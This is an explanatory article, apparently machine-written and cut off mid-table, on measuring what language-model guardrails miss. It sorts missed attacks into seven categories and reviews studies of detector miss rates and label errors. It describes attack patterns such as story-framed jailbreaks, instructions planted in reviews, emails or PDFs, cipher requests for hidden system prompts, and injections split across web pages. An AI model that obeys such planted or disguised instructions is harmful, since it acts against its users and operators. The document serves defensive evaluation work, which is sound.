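# What language-model guardrails miss: sorting false negatives into seven categories

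## What a guardrail does and what counts as a miss

A guardrail is a separate check that developers put around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads text going into or out of the model and allows it, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or a slower check. Developers add guardrails because the model's own safety training is imperfect, and because many applications now feed the model unvetted text, such as emails, web pages and search results.

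Guardrails make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless input that the guardrail labels an attack. A miss, or false negative, is an attack that the guardrail labels harmless. Operators hear about false alarms because users complain, but a miss may leave no trace except a log entry marked "harmless".

Misses fall into seven categories. A direct jailbreak is a message in which the user tries to make the model break its safety rules, and roleplay presents such a request as a story or a game. Indirect injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. Prompt leakage gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions, and tool abuse gets it to misuse the outside software it can operate. Obfuscation changes how a text is written so that a detector has trouble interpreting it, while multi-turn staging spreads an attack over several innocent-looking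 messages. In each case the guardrail lacked some information, and what it lacked depends largely on the type of guardrail and where it is placed.

### Kinds of guardrail and where they read

The simplest guardrail is a list of rules. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails against jailbreaks, says that keyword lists and regular expressions need little compute and are easy to inspect, but are weak against any technique that whoever wrote them did not foresee.

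A small text classifier handles unfamiliar wording better. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. It reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time and labels them benign or malicious. It receives only the text, with no separate information about who wrote it, what the user asked for, or what the model is about to do with it.

A safety model with a harm policy is a larger language model fine-tuned to judge text against a list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes running it either on the user's prompt alone or on the prompt and reply together, which lets it judge the reply in context.

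An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether an input is an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) built one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored each input by the probability the model gave to "Yes" against "No". Judges understand language far better than small classifiers do, but they also follow instructions, including any in the text they are inspecting. When Biswas ended about 210 malicious inputs with a line addressed to the judge, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same line made two small classifiers catch more of the attacks, because it resembled attack wording.

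A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input, rather than text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Running a probe requires access to them, so in practice only an operator hosting an open-weight model can do it.

The last kind checks tool calls, the requests a model sends to outside software. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* uses a language model for this and gives it the user's goal and the proposed tool call, which a text classifier never gets. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model tries to call both a weather function and a money transfer function. The check stops the transfer because it is unrelated to the weather. The check runs again when a tool returns its result.

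A guardrail's position matters as much as how it works. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five positions, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes when each one runs. The right-hand column below follows from that timing.

| Position | What the guardrail reads | What it has no view of |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, on arrival | Documents and tool results that arrive later |
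| Retrieval | Passages fetched for the model | What the model will do with them |
| Dialog | The course of the conversation | Text that enters outside the conversation |
| Execution | Tool calls, their arguments and their results | Harm that needs no tool |
| Output | The model's reply | Actions that tools have already carried out |

According to NVIDIA, input and output checks are the most common guardrails. An application that has only those two doesn't check its retrieved documents or tool calls, so an email containing an attack may never pass through the input check, however good that check is.

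### A miss against which policy?

People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely, and the two can overlap, but a detector has to look for different things to catch each. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines a jailbreak as a malicious instruction designed to override a model's built-in safety features. It defines a prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way applications add untrusted text to the model's input, to make the model follow unintended instructions.

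A jailbreak usually ends in a request for something harmful, but an injection may be a request for something ordinary. The sample injection for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version of the classifier, released in 2024, is an instruction to recommend one product over all others. A shop could legitimately put that line in its own assistant's instructions, but it becomes an attack when a stranger plants it in a product review. A classifier that receives only the string cannot distinguish the two cases.

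Meta dropped the separate injection label in version 2 because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Under the current model card, a prompt is malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or likely to work. Letting the product line through is therefore correct under the current policy, although it was a miss under the first.

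Other makers set different limits on what their guardrails should catch. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that this injection detector does not detect jailbreaks or handle prompts in languages other than English. Conversely, when Wang and colleagues tested guardrails built on language models to stop jailbreaks on 203 injection samples, they found the guardrails' ability to filter them "modest at best". OpenAI's tool check measures actions against the user's goal. If the user asks for something harmful and the model's tool call serves that request, the call counts as aligned, and another guardrail has to stop it.

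A miss is defined against a stated policy, so anyone counting misses should write the policy down first. It also helps to note whose policy it is. If the detector misses an attack that its maker promised to catch, the detector is defective. An attack that the operator cares about but the maker never promised to catch is a gap in coverage rather than a problem with the detector's accuracy.

### Recall, miss rate, false alarms and the threshold

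Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are attacks. The guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 catches | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guardrail catches, here 90 out of 100. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. People often misread these figures because recall and the false-positive rate have different denominators. Even with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, more than half of the 189 flagged messages are harmless. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because this guardrail labels 98.9% of messages correctly, while one that passed every message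 would label 99% correctly.

Most guardrails produce a score and treat an input as an attack if its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The operator chooses the threshold, and a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Threshold values also aren't comparable between detectors. OpenAI's sample configuration uses 0.7, while the three classifiers that Biswas tested ran at thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028.

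Those low values came from a standard procedure. Biswas took a public collection of direct injections and harmless prompts from the company deepset and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts. Biswas then ran the detectors, with the same thresholds, on 210 injections placed at the end of ordinary documents and on 396 jailbreak prompts. Of the injections, 60 carried scams or misinformation and 150 were "hijack" injections, which only change what the model does (making it translate its answer, for example). The miss rates were as follows.

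| Test set | Protect AI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Injected scams and misinformation | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Injected hijacks | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

Meta reports 97.5% recall for the 86M model at a 1% false-positive rate, on a private test of direct jailbreaks. Biswas's first row puts it at about 47% with the same false-positive target. Both figures can be accurate, since they cover different attacks. Meta's policy also matters when interpreting the hijack row, because an instruction to translate an answer need not explicitly try to override anything. Biswas removed the mildest test items, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to pass them. The remaining items are still close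 to the limit of what Meta says the model is meant to detect.

In the bottom row, Protect AI's detector caught 86% of jailbreaks, although the company says the detector does not cover them. The page for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists among its datasets the jailbreak collection that Biswas used, so the score may be high partly because the detector had already seen some of the examples.

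At the same thresholds, the false-positive rate rose from 1% on deepset's prompts to 39.7% on harmless documents for the Protect AI detector and to 14.5% for the larger Prompt Guard.

Biswas's headline result is that the detectors were highly confident when they missed attacks. He averaged one minus the attack score over the missed attacks and got between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure. Much of this follows from the definition of a miss, as he acknowledges, since with a threshold of 0.004 every miss scores below 0.004. But the missed attacks averaged roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well under the thresholds. An operator who reviews only the inputs a detector was unsure about would not find these attacks.

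### When a miss becomes a successful attack

When a guardrail lets an attack through, the main model may still refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. They report the two rates separately, and the rates can differ widely. The first version of Prompt Guard missed all 315 harmful requests in Bengali and every attack by X-Teaming, an automated method that adapts its approach over a conversation. The protected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave a seriously harmful reply to 4.4% of the Bengali requests and 91% of the X-Teaming attacks. At those rates, the ten misses in the worked table would lead to fewer than one harmful reply in the first case and about nine in the second.

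The distinction also makes input and output checks hard to compare. WildGuard, an open safety model, passed 79.7% of the Bengali requests when it read the request alone and 3.5% when it read the reply as well. The second figure is low largely because Wang and colleagues count a miss on the output side only when a harmful reply gets through, and only 4.4% of the requests drew one without a guardrail. If the model's replies were much the same with and without the output check, the check stopped about three harmful replies out of fourteen.

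Attacks on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can also reach the model without succeeding. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of indirect injection against one agent system. By one scoring method, the attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model, but the run met neither the full nor the partial criterion for success. A second scoring method gave nearly the same rate of full success but a higher rate of partial compliance (7.3%, against 2.0% by the first method), so "success" needs a written definition, as "miss" does.

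Biswas tested whether guardrails mostly miss weak attacks by giving all 210 document injections to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a request to summarise the document and no other defence. For some categories, a program checked the output for a sign such as an emoji or a change of language; for the rest, another language model judged whether the target had followed the injected instruction. Biswas subtracted the rate at which the same behaviour appeared with clean documents. Overall, 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller.

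He calls two of the detectors production detectors: Protect AI's and the 86M Prompt Guard. For these, he gives success rates of 0.39 to 0.44 among missed attacks and 0.37 to 0.46 among caught ones, though his table lists one missed-attack rate of 0.38. The two detectors let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

Many of the missed attacks took control of a live model's output, so the misses were not just disagreements over labels. The stronger claim, that the detectors offer "no protective selectivity", is less certain. Biswas bases it on overlapping confidence intervals, and the intervals are wide. For Protect AI's detector on the larger model, a rough calculation from the counts suggests that missed attacks could have succeeded anywhere from 22 percentage points less often than caught ones to 6 points more often. The two groups also contain different attacks. The 86M Prompt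 Guard missed 104 hijacks and 13 scams or pieces of misinformation, while its catches split almost evenly between the two kinds. Since emoji hijacks worked every time and other categories worked far less often, similar averages could hide real differences within a category. An attack also counts as a success whenever the model obeys, even if the result does little harm, such as a summary full of emoji. A larger model with its own defences might obey much less often.

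Other work suggests that a detector can be better at spotting failed attacks than successful ones, or the reverse. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods that read a model's internals, using 2,000 indirect injections for each of two open models and 1,000 harmless controls. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe called PIShield scored 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention drifts from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. On all attacks combined, PIShield scored 0.793 and Attention Tracker scored 0.794.

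Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant injection is easy for a probe to recognise and for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and steers the reply more. They work for a security vendor, adapted the methods from their original settings, and added attacks they had strengthened until they worked, so the exact values won't carry over to other systems. But the reversal between the two methods appeared on both models they tested.

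## Collecting misses that are real

A raw list of misses from a public benchmark is not ready to sort. Some entries are harmless texts with the wrong label, and some are attacks that never reached the guardrail. The list also leaves out attacks that the guardrail caught only because it had seen similar ones in training. To get a usable list, an evaluator needs test data that is new to the guardrail. The evaluator then runs the guardrail by itself at a fixed threshold, collects the attacks it let through, and reads them against the written policy.

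### Test data the guardrail has not seen

Developers train guardrails on public collections of attacks, and evaluators often test on the same collections. Even when no text appears in both the training and test portions, texts from one collection share a format, a style and often an author.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract passwords, and harmless material such as emails from the energy company Enron. He trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in two ways.

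Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the texts and divides them into five parts. The evaluator trains the probe on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Every part contains texts from nearly every dataset, so the probe has always trained on texts closely related to those it is tested on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

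He measured AUC, also called AUROC, which was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out. Out of 1,000 pairs of an attack and a harmless text, the probe ranked about 4 in the wrong order in the first test and 88 in the second. Testing on the datasets' official test portions didn't expose the problem either (0.997), because those texts came from the same sources as the training data. On three other models, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

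Results varied widely around these averages. On one mixed set of jailbreaks and injections, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test portion and 69.1% when the probe was trained without that dataset. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When AdvBench and HarmBench were each held out, the probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second, though both are sets of plain harmful requests.

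A detector can do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a text comes from, because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. For example, a probe that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label every Enron email harmless without having learned anything about attacks. To test whether the activations reveal a text's source, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset each text came from. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time on the activations the main probe used, and 96.6% on features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable pieces.

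It is harder to show that the probe relied on this information. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after he removed each dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight when at least one of the datasets was removed, which suggests they worked as shortcuts. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim they cause the gap. He also tried removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference, so some of the signs of a text's origin seem to also be signs of an attack. Some of the drop may also come from differences in scale, because the pooled AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

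An operator who has bought or downloaded a guardrail can't retrain it 17 times. The nearest substitute is to leave every dataset named in the guardrail's documentation out of the test set, and test on texts written after its release or on the operator's own traffic. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

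Those are accuracy figures, though, and the public portion includes about 500 harmless prompts while the new portion has 10. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught around 90% of the public attacks and about a third of the new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B appears to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only about 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the harmless prompts. Recall is therefore a better measure for comparing old and new test data. Young also acknowledges that he can't prove Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts. The new ones may be harder, since he wrote them in styles he expected to work.

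Asking a language model to write new attacks takes less work, but the attacks may not be very new. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on 50 generated prompts and acknowledged that the generator may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. One version of the detector scored an F1 (a single figure combining recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 0.87 on that set and 0.67 on 200 held-out prompts from a public benchmark.

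### What production guardrails missed on Fomin's sets

Fomin ran several existing guardrails on the same collection. His indirect injections are embedded in emails, code and tables. His agentic set consists of 1,054 cases in which the injected instruction arrives in a tool's result.

| Guardrail | Indirect injections caught | Agentic injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 37.3% | could not run | 0.4% |
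| Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.4% | could not run | 3.0% |
| LLM judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 8.0% | not given separately | 4.2% |
| deepset v2 | over 99.9% | not given separately | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 6.8% |

The two "could not run" entries are not misses. Neither of Meta's guardrails accepts tool descriptions as input, so Fomin could not fairly test them on the agentic cases. Llama Guard's 27.4% should also be read with care, because the model checks texts against a list of harms and many injections contain ordinary requests. The deepset detector caught nearly all the attacks only because it flagged nearly all inputs, including harmless ones.

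The table makes the probe look a little better than it is, since the probe was allowed more false alarms than most of the other guardrails. Fomin also compared them at equal false-positive rates. At 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. At 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard caught 37.3%, which contradicts the claim in his introduction that probes lead on indirect attacks at matched rates. The probe caught 99.2% of agentic injections, but one built the same way on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Fomin held datasets out from his own probe's training but had no control over what the other guardrails had trained on. Any overlap with the test data would have inflated their recall.

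### Fix the settings before looking at the results

The threshold decides which attacks count as misses, so the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the test results. Fomin found that his probe's best F1 came at a threshold of 0.01 on two datasets and 0.73 on another. An evaluator who picks the best threshold for each dataset afterwards is using the test labels to remove misses, which no operator can do with live traffic.

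If the guardrail is already running, the right threshold is the one in use. Otherwise, the evaluator can choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on a sample of harmless traffic, as Biswas did. The sample has to resemble the traffic the guardrail will screen, since his detectors raised far more false alarms on ordinary documents than on the prompts he had used to set their thresholds.

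Other settings can matter just as much. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions for his LLM judge on 10,054 prompts. They caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false-positive rates of 1.4% and 18.9% respectively. The version with 93% recall, which told the judge to act as a security analyst, also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Young tried seven prompt templates on five guardrails. Accuracy varied by 1 point for Qwen3Guard and by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google model. If a classifier has a short input limit, the evaluator also needs to record the method used to split long texts. Fomin cut them into 512-token pieces for Prompt Guard and kept the highest score.

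### Run the guardrail alone, on what it would really receive

When an application refuses a request, either the guardrail or the main model may have refused it. An evaluator who attributes every refusal to the guardrail will undercount its misses, because some of those requests got past the guardrail and were refused by the main model.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. They put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images. When WildGuard blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed sentence and never passes the prompt to the model, so searching the stored replies for that exact sentence identifies the guardrail's refusals. They used 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack style.

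| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the first row, the guardrail received nothing it could classify. Zhang and colleagues checked this on another model by sending 100 plainly worded harmful requests, first as text and then as images. WildGuard blocked all of them as text and none as images. It also passed all 200 harmless image inputs, so its verdict didn't depend on what the image contained. They describe such a guardrail as "blind, not inaccurate". A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 requests in each form. An attack in a format the guardrail can't read belongs on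 the list as a gap in coverage, because retraining the text classifier won't help.

Counting refusals can hide this gap. On one of the models, the system with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 requests sent as images, but the guardrail blocked none of them.

The last row of the table describes an error that can't happen in a deployed system. Benchmarks often store the original harmful request next to the disguised version an attacker would send, and an evaluator's code can pass the wrong one to the guardrail. This mistake cut the measured attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%, which looks like excellent detection. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test systems and one widely used benchmark and found that their prompt storage allows the same mistake. The researchers found no published score inflated by it, so its frequency remains unknown.

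To measure how much harm WildGuard prevented, Zhang and colleagues compared each system with the same model running unguarded. WildGuard's share of refusals doesn't measure this, since the model might have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway. WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it was given the attack as sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it was given the plain request.

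The simplest way to collect misses is to run the guardrail without the main model, send it exactly the input it would receive in the application, and store its verdict with that input. A second run with the main model attached can then show which misses led to harm.

Some outputs will contain no verdict. In 13.6% of Young's tests, Nemotron-Safety-8B, an NVIDIA guardrail model, answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Whether that is a miss depends on how the application handles a missing verdict. If it lets the message through, the attack got past the guardrail, but the evaluator should mark it as a formatting failure because the guardrail never classified the text as harmless.

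### Read the misses and check their labels

Every attack that scored below the threshold is now a candidate miss, but many candidates are labelling errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a review of 1,420 benchmark failures by HaloGuard, an open safety classifier. The benchmark's label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the guardrail was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and 41 were controversial. The count includes false alarms as well as misses, and the developers who did the review have an interest in blaming the labels, so the 51.5% rate can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks. It is still high enough that the labels of candidate misses need to be checked.

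GLiGuard is a small classifier that labels both prompts and replies. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) read through a subset of its errors on five benchmarks. They describe the share of debatable labels as substantial but give no count. Their examples are more useful than a count would be, because different kinds of debatable label call for different decisions.

Some of the prompts labelled unsafe are harmless on any ordinary reading. One asks how to "wipe out the competition", another asks how to avoid getting drawn into illegal gambling, and a third asks for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number. These should be removed from the list of misses because the guardrail classified them correctly, and keeping them would lead someone to try to fix a weakness that doesn't exist.

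Other misses are accounts of injuries, such as a fall from a bicycle. All the misses that Zaratiana and colleagues examined from OpenAI's moderation benchmark were first-person stories of injury or self-harm. None was a request for harmful instructions, but an operator might still want a guardrail to flag a user's description of self-harm, perhaps to offer support. Whether such a message counts as a miss depends on the written policy, and it doesn't count if the policy covers only attacks on the model.

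A third kind is a fragment, a short line cut out of a longer conversation and labelled unsafe because of what surrounded it. Many misses from the benchmark Aegis 2.0 were fragments, such as "Yes, that is the one". No detector could classify that line from its words alone. The evaluator should find the full conversation and give the guardrail as much of it as the guardrail would receive in the application. If the guardrail then catches the attack, there was no miss. If it would receive only the single line in the application, the miss is real, but the missing context caused it, as in multi-turn staging. If the rest of the conversation is lost, the evaluator has to discard the fragment.

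GLiGuard passed harmful requests placed inside long, elaborate stories, and its developers accept these as genuine errors. They suggest that the length of the story dilutes the signs of harm. Such a miss counts as real if the request would still be harmful without the story.

A label can also belong to a different text from the one being tested. The dataset BeaverTails labels replies, so an evaluator who uses only its prompts may call a prompt harmful because the reply to it was. In a test of this effect reported in *HoloAegis* (2026), one detector's average AUC was 0.885 on prompts and 0.899 on replies, with the widest gap for illegal acts (0.798 against 0.834). The effect on the average is small, but a single label taken from a reply can still put a harmless prompt on the list of misses.

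When there are too many texts for people to read, language models can label them first. In the benchmark described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), several models relabelled 32,460 texts from nine datasets under one scheme, and people then adjudicated the labels. For a list of misses, at least two people should read each text without seeing the score. Young's annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on his new prompts (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But agreement doesn't settle whether the policy covers a text. In one of his prompts, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which is an attack under some policies and a routine question under others.

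Checking only the misses makes a guardrail look better than it is. Zaratiana and colleagues found that one benchmark had labelled a request for a hit man as safe, which they noticed because GLiGuard flagged it. If GLiGuard had passed the request, the log would have shown a correct pass and nobody would have checked the label.

The earlier worked example had 10 misses among 100 attacks, and 9,801 correct passes. If reviewers find that 5 of the 10 misses were harmless, the miss rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 out of 95). If, in addition, one in a thousand of the "correct passes" was really an attack, that adds about 10 misses and raises the rate to 14.3% (15 out of 105). Reviewers should therefore also apply the same rules to a random sample of the passes labelled harmless and a sample of the catches.

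### A checklist for accepting a miss

A miss goes forward for sorting if all of these hold:

1. The text comes from a source that, as far as anyone can tell, the guardrail's makers did not use in training.
2. The evaluator fixed the threshold, prompt template and method of splitting long texts before seeing the results.
3. The log shows the guardrail's own verdict, separate from anything the main model did.
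4. The guardrail received the text it would receive in the application, with the same context and no access to a plain version of a disguised request.
5. At least two people, reading without the score, agree that the text is an attack under the written policy.
6. The label belongs to this text, and not to a reply or a longer conversation.
7. The record states whether the guardrail's maker promised to catch this kind of attack, and whether the guardrail could read the part that contained it.

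A miss that fails the first condition can stay on the list, since the guardrail let the attack through despite having seen similar ones, but it shouldn't count toward an estimate of the miss rate on new attacks. If reviewers can't agree on whether a text meets the fifth condition, it should go in a separate group marked "disputed", with the group's size reported next to the miss rate.

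## Sorting the misses into seven categories

A coder, who may be a person or a language model, reads each accepted miss and assigns it to one of the seven categories. Two coders can agree reliably only if they use the same definitions and handle borderline cases the same way.

| Category | Include when | Exclude when | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | The user's own message tries to make the model break its safety rules | The message goes against the operator's rules only | A user says the safety rules no longer apply and asks for something they forbid |
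| Roleplay | The text gives the model a character to play, or sets the request in a story, game or imagined world | The user claims a real job or purpose, such as research | A user asks for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a heist novel |
| Indirect injection | The instruction is in material that the model reads for the user | The user asked the model to follow the material, and the instruction does what the user would expect | A product review contains an instruction to recommend one brand |
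| Prompt leakage | The attacker wants the model's hidden instructions or secrets stored in them | The attacker wants other data, such as customer records | A customer asks a support bot for the discount rules in its hidden instructions |
| Tool abuse | The attacker wants a tool call, or arguments to one, that would harm the user or operator | The attack changes only what the model writes | An email contains a request to forward the user's invoices to a stranger |
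| Obfuscation | The attacker has encoded, respelled, translated or cut up the text, so a detector may fail to read it | The words are plain, and only the page layout hides them from people | A request arrives in a simple cipher |
| Multi-turn staging | The attack needs several messages, and none is an attack by itself | One message contains the whole attack, even if it takes effect later | A user assembles a forbidden plan from five innocent questions |

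Some attacks fit none of these rows. A user might get a translation tool to write code, or send a request designed only to run up the operator's computing bill. Coders should put such cases in a group called "other" and reread them now and then, because a large group means the scheme needs another category.

A harmful request with no argument or persona attached counts as a direct jailbreak if the written policy covers it. Marking these requests as "plain" helps because they contain no attempt to override instructions, which is what some detectors look for. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, kept a similar group when they labelled 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian language model. In 110 of them, the students made the request without using any technique.

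### What the coder needs to see

The coder may not be able to tell from the words alone whether a text is an attack, as with the line recommending one product, so they also need its source and the user's task. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that an instruction inside a document is legitimate if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions. Other messages and the list of available tools also matter for some categories. When something essential is missing, the coder should write "insufficient information", as Chang and colleagues' labelling software does.

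A user's permission to follow a document doesn't cover every instruction in it. In one real attack that Chang and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude to follow the setup steps in a PDF, and one step was a disguised destructive command. This is still an indirect injection, because the user agreed to a setup procedure and not to the damage.

Chang and colleagues also label an attack by what it was designed to cause and separately report what happened. An email written to trigger a payment counts as tool abuse even if the model did not act on it. Otherwise the same attack could fall into different categories when tested on different models.

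The coder should decode any disguised text before applying the other definitions. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which classifies the ways attackers word prompt injections, puts this step first because the remaining tests apply to the decoded instruction. For example, a coder who only identifies a message as a cipher won't learn that it asked for the hidden instructions.

Researchers define roleplay differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put requests presented as academic research in the same family as roleplay. Damianakis and Psounis classify requests set in a fictional world as scenario framing and those that claim a real-world purpose as social engineering. The table follows Damianakis and Psounis because a guardrail can recognise a story from the text but can't check whether someone really is a researcher.

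Obfuscation is harder to define. Chang and colleagues ask whether a reviewer would have to translate, decode or reassemble the instruction to understand it. That test covers ciphers but leaves out odd spellings that a person can read easily and a small classifier may not. Damianakis and Psounis also count rewording, which is hard to judge without the original, and text in another language. Coders who include the latter should mark those cases separately, since a person writing in their own language isn't disguising anything.

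An attack counts as multi-turn staging only if its parts arrive in separate messages, and separate documents count as separate messages here. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page carried the first half of the instructions and a second page carried the rest. This is staging if neither page would be an attack on its own. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction that made the assistant wait for the user's next reply and then save a malicious rule in its memory. This isn't staging, because a guardrail checking the document would have received the whole attack at once.

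### Why one miss can have several labels

The seven categories describe different aspects of an attack. Direct jailbreak and indirect injection describe where the text came from, and roleplay describes how the attacker frames it. Prompt leakage and tool abuse are goals. Obfuscation describes how the text is written, and multi-turn staging describes how the attack is spread over time. Most of these aspects apply to any single attack, so it can fit several categories. For example, an email can carry an indirect injection that is written in cipher and targets a payment tool.

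The direct jailbreak category is slightly untidy because it also involves a goal, breaking the safety rules. A user who only wants to read the hidden instructions breaks the operator's secrecy rule, not a safety rule, so that miss gets only the prompt leakage label.

Overlap is common. Giarrusso and colleagues assigned 2,457 category labels to their conversations, an average of 1.8 each. Damianakis and Psounis, who sort by wording alone, found that the median attack template in 13 benchmarks used two of their six classes, and only 38.3% used one. Part of this overlap follows from their definitions. One class covers manipulating the instruction itself, and 99.2% of the templates belong to it because every injection gives an instruction. They report that obfuscation appeared alone in only 4 of 252 templates, but the class it usually appeared with was this one.

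Combinations are worth recording because benchmarks cover them unevenly. Chang and colleagues describe attacks by nine two-way properties, such as visible or hidden, which gives 144 possible pairings of their values. Nine benchmarks together lacked 19 of these pairings. To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers took 40 benchmark attacks that had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence. They rewrote each one to depend on a condition, stay on the user's topic and alter only content, and seven then succeeded. The rewrites changed several properties at once, so the result can't show which one mattered.

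### All the labels or just one

Under the first coding scheme, the coder records every category that fits a miss. Under the second, the coder checks the categories in a fixed order and records only the first that fits. One workable order is multi-turn staging, indirect injection, tool abuse, prompt leakage, obfuscation, roleplay, direct jailbreak. It starts with categories for which a guardrail usually needs information from outside the text, such as earlier messages or the text's source, and ends with the most general category. If direct jailbreak came first, almost no misses would be coded as roleplay, because most roleplay attacks also try to break the safety rules.

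Here are eight invented misses under both schemes.

| | Miss | All labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user orders the model to drop its safety rules | Direct jailbreak | Direct jailbreak |
| 2 | A user asks for forbidden instructions inside a heist story | Direct jailbreak, roleplay | Roleplay |
| 3 | A product review tells a shopping assistant to praise one brand | Indirect injection | Indirect injection |
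| 4 | An email tells an assistant to forward invoices to a stranger | Indirect injection, tool abuse | Indirect injection |
| 5 | A user asks, in cipher, for a bot's hidden instructions | Prompt leakage, obfuscation | Prompt leakage |
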